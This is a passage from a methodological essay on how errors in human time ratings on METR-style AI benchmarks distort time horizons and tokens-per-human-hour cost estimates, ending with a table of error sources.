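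If the errors are independent, the 14% widening of the confidence intervals means that the error from human times is about 55% as large as all the other errors combined. The 14% figure itself doesn't apply to F. If F covers only a fixed set of tasks and the token counts are exact, nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the human times. If F is meant to describe research work in general, the choice of tasks adds a large error of its own, and the human times account for less of the uncertainty.

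The shared error that shifted horizons 2.3-fold also shifts F by the same factor, in the opposite direction. If all the hours are too low by a factor of 2.3, horizons are too low by that factor and F is too high by it. Their product stays the same because it is the number of tokens an AI would use on a task as long as its horizon. For example, a 12-hour horizon and an F of 500,000 give 6 million tokens. Correcting the hours would change the horizon to 27.6 hours and F to about 217,000, which still gives 6 million.

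A factor of 2.3 is large compared with METR's published uncertainty. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models.

Counting failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. If it increases the hours for the tasks in F by the same percentage, F falls by 22% to 32%. This conversion is rough because a horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, whereas F may come from much shorter ones. It also applies only to employers who would have to pay for similar failures.

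Doubling times changed by less than 10%. The equivalent for F is a comparison between two AI models on the same tasks, and human hours cancel out of that comparison. If a new model completes each task with 40% fewer tokens, F falls by 40% whatever the hours are. Human hours affect the comparison only when the models do different tasks or when the analyst uses the hours as weights.

Horizons can be uncertain while their growth is fairly certain because the errors affect all models together. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same time rating vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. They also argue that even tenfold errors wouldn't overturn their forecast that AI agents will do days or weeks of software work within a decade. At one doubling every seven months, a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about two years of growth,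 and an error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months.

Cost comparisons don't have that protection, and whether an error matters depends on how close the two costs are. If AI labor costs $5 per human hour and the wage is $100, the AI is 20 times cheaper. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction leaves it between 9 and 46 times cheaper, so the employer's decision doesn't change. If AI labor costs $60, the same error means its true cost could be anywhere from $26 to $138, and the person may be the cheaper choice.

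### Human minutes and difficulty for AI

Even accurate human times may be a poor guide to how hard short tasks are for an AI. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

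They didn't measure tokens, so estimating the effect on F requires an assumption. Suppose token use follows difficulty, and a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task are equally difficult, so an AI uses about 100,000 tokens on each. F is then 3 million tokens per human hour on the short task and 200,000 on the longer one. That difference is real for an employer who needs both tasks done, because the AI replaces 15 times as much human work on the longer one. But an analyst would be wrong to extend the fall in F to tasks of several hours, where difficulty rises with human time again.

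Errors in the human times may cause part of the flatness. Reading instructions takes up much of the time on short tasks, so one may have a longer rated time than another only because its instructions are longer. Random errors in the ratings also flatten this kind of curve. Nguyen and Fithian can't separate these explanations because they assume for their analysis that the human times are meaningful and well measured.

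The flat range also makes mistakes in the ratings harder to detect. An AI would succeed about as often on a 5-minute task as on a 20-minute one, so its success rate would not reveal that a task rated at 20 minutes really takes 5. F would be four times too low on that task.

For current AI models, the finding has little effect on time horizons. The largest changes were in six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the flexible curve nearly matched METR's. Analysts estimating the cost of research labor can avoid most of the problem by leaving out tasks under half an hour. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could also start to rise more slowly or more quickly with length on tasks longer than the current ones, which take people up to 30 hours. If so, an F from eight-hour tasks may be a poor guide to projects of several weeks.

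### False trends across task lengths

Errors in human hours can make AI labor appear to become cheaper or more expensive as tasks get longer. This happens most easily when an analyst plots F against the same human hours used to calculate it. An unusually slow baseliner makes a task look longer and lowers its F, while an unusually fast one does the opposite. Together, these errors produce a downward slope even if the true F is the same for every task.

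Errors in human hours can create a substantial false trend in tokens per human hour (F). Suppose tasks' true lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 15 minutes to 16 hours, and an AI always uses 500,000 tokens per human hour. With two baselines per task and a spread of 2.3, a straight line fitted to the logarithms makes F appear to fall by a factor of about 2.2 from the shortest tasks to the longest. With one baseline per task, F appears to fall by a factor of 3.8. Adding more tasks doesn't remove the false trend, and makes it look more certain.

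An analyst who already has two baselines per task can remove this error by using one person's time to sort the tasks by length and the other's to calculate F. A slow attempt then affects either the task's position in the order or its F, but not both. This works only for random differences, because a rule that makes both people's times too short on long tasks would still distort the result.

Leaving out failed attempts can understate human hours more on long tasks than on short ones. On the curve for METR's baseliners in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the success rate falls from about 78% on ten-minute tasks to 30% on eight-hour ones. If failures take as long as successes and an employer pays for them, the true hours are 1.3 times the rating on the short tasks and 3.3 times on the long ones. A constant F would then appear to rise by a factor of 2.6. Extended to one-month tasks,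 the curve gives a success rate of 3%, or true hours 33 times the rating. These corrections are probably too large, given METR's pay terms.

Matching stronger people to harder tasks also makes F appear to rise. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this bias with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed. Of the biases in the post, this is the only one ErnestScribbler says could also change the doubling time of horizons.

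A length-related error can also hide a real trend. Suppose an AI uses 500,000 tokens per human hour on one-hour tasks and 1 million on 16-hour tasks, so AI labor costs twice as much per human hour on the longer tasks. If someone estimates that the 16-hour tasks take 32 hours, F will be 500,000 for both. This is a serious possibility because the durations of most of METR's longest tasks are estimates.

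The wide range of task lengths protects METR's doubling times from such errors, but it does not protect F. F may differ by only a factor of two or three between short and long tasks, in which case a twofold error can account for most of the trend.

Errors in human hours are less likely to explain larger differences in cost per human hour. In Toby Ord's figures for GPT-5, the cost per human hour rises about ninefold between 45-minute and 2-hour tasks. Errors in human hours could explain the whole rise only if METR's 2-hour ratings were about nine times too low relative to its 45-minute ratings, which is hard to believe for tasks so close in length.

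### Tasks the AI solved

Analysts often calculate F only from tasks that the AI completed, since only those replaced any human work. This makes F too low for two reasons. The AI probably used fewer tokens on the tasks it solved than it would need for the others, and the time ratings for solved tasks are more likely to be too long.

Suppose METR rates a group of tasks at 4 hours each, but half of them really take 2 hours and half take 8. An AI solves 60% of the 2-hour tasks and 30% of the 8-hour ones. Two thirds of the solved tasks are therefore 2-hour tasks, and the geometric mean of the solved tasks' true lengths is 3.2 hours. An analyst who uses the 4-hour rating gets an F that is 21% too low, even though the ratings were right on average, on a logarithmic scale, across the whole group.

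Rerunning the failed tasks a few times won't remove this bias. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted a task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Whether an AI succeeds depends heavily on the task, so dropping the failures mostly removes whole tasks.

The distortion in hours should be small where AI success hardly depends on human time, as with tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. It may also be small on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of real freelance programming jobs, because OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. This surprised METR, since price should be a decent proxy for hours. The lower token use on solved tasks remains a problem in both cases.

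Test developers also select the tasks. METR says that, like most developers of such tests, it mainly makes tasks that AI models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If these tasks are harder for AI than ordinary work of the same length, an F calculated from the whole set is too high for ordinary work. Keeping only the solved tasks lowers F, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

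### Sources of error in F

In the table, "calculated" means the size follows from a between-person spread of 2.3 or from the assumptions in the examples above. The last column is about adding tasks timed or estimated in the same way.

| Source of error | Effect on F | Size | Do more tasks reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random differences between baseliners | Too high or too low | 2.2 to 2.3 times for one attempt; about 8% with two baselines on each of 50 tasks (calculated) | Yes |
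| A pool faster than the workers in question | Too high | Unmeasured; 2.3 times in ErnestScribbler's stress test | No |
| Newcomers' hours used for familiar workers | Too low | 5 to 18 times on four short repairs | No |
| Failed human attempts left out | Too high for employers who pay for failures | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% when failures count, which implies an F 22% to 32% lower | No |
| Geometric mean of human times used for a budget | Too high | About 25% | No |
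| Ordinary average of F across tasks with uncertain hours | Too high | 41% with one baseline per task, 19% with two (calculated) | No, but more baselines per task do |
| F plotted against the hours used to calculate it | Appears to fall as tasks get longer | 2.2 times between 15 minutes and 16 hours with two baselines per task (calculated) | No, but more baselines per task do |
| Stronger people on longer tasks | Appears to rise as tasks get longer | Unmeasured | No |
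| Estimated durations for long tasks | Too high or too low, mainly on long tasks | Unmeasured; affects 26 of METR's 31 longest tasks | Only the independent part |
| Only solved tasks counted | Too low | 21% from the hours alone (calculated) | No |
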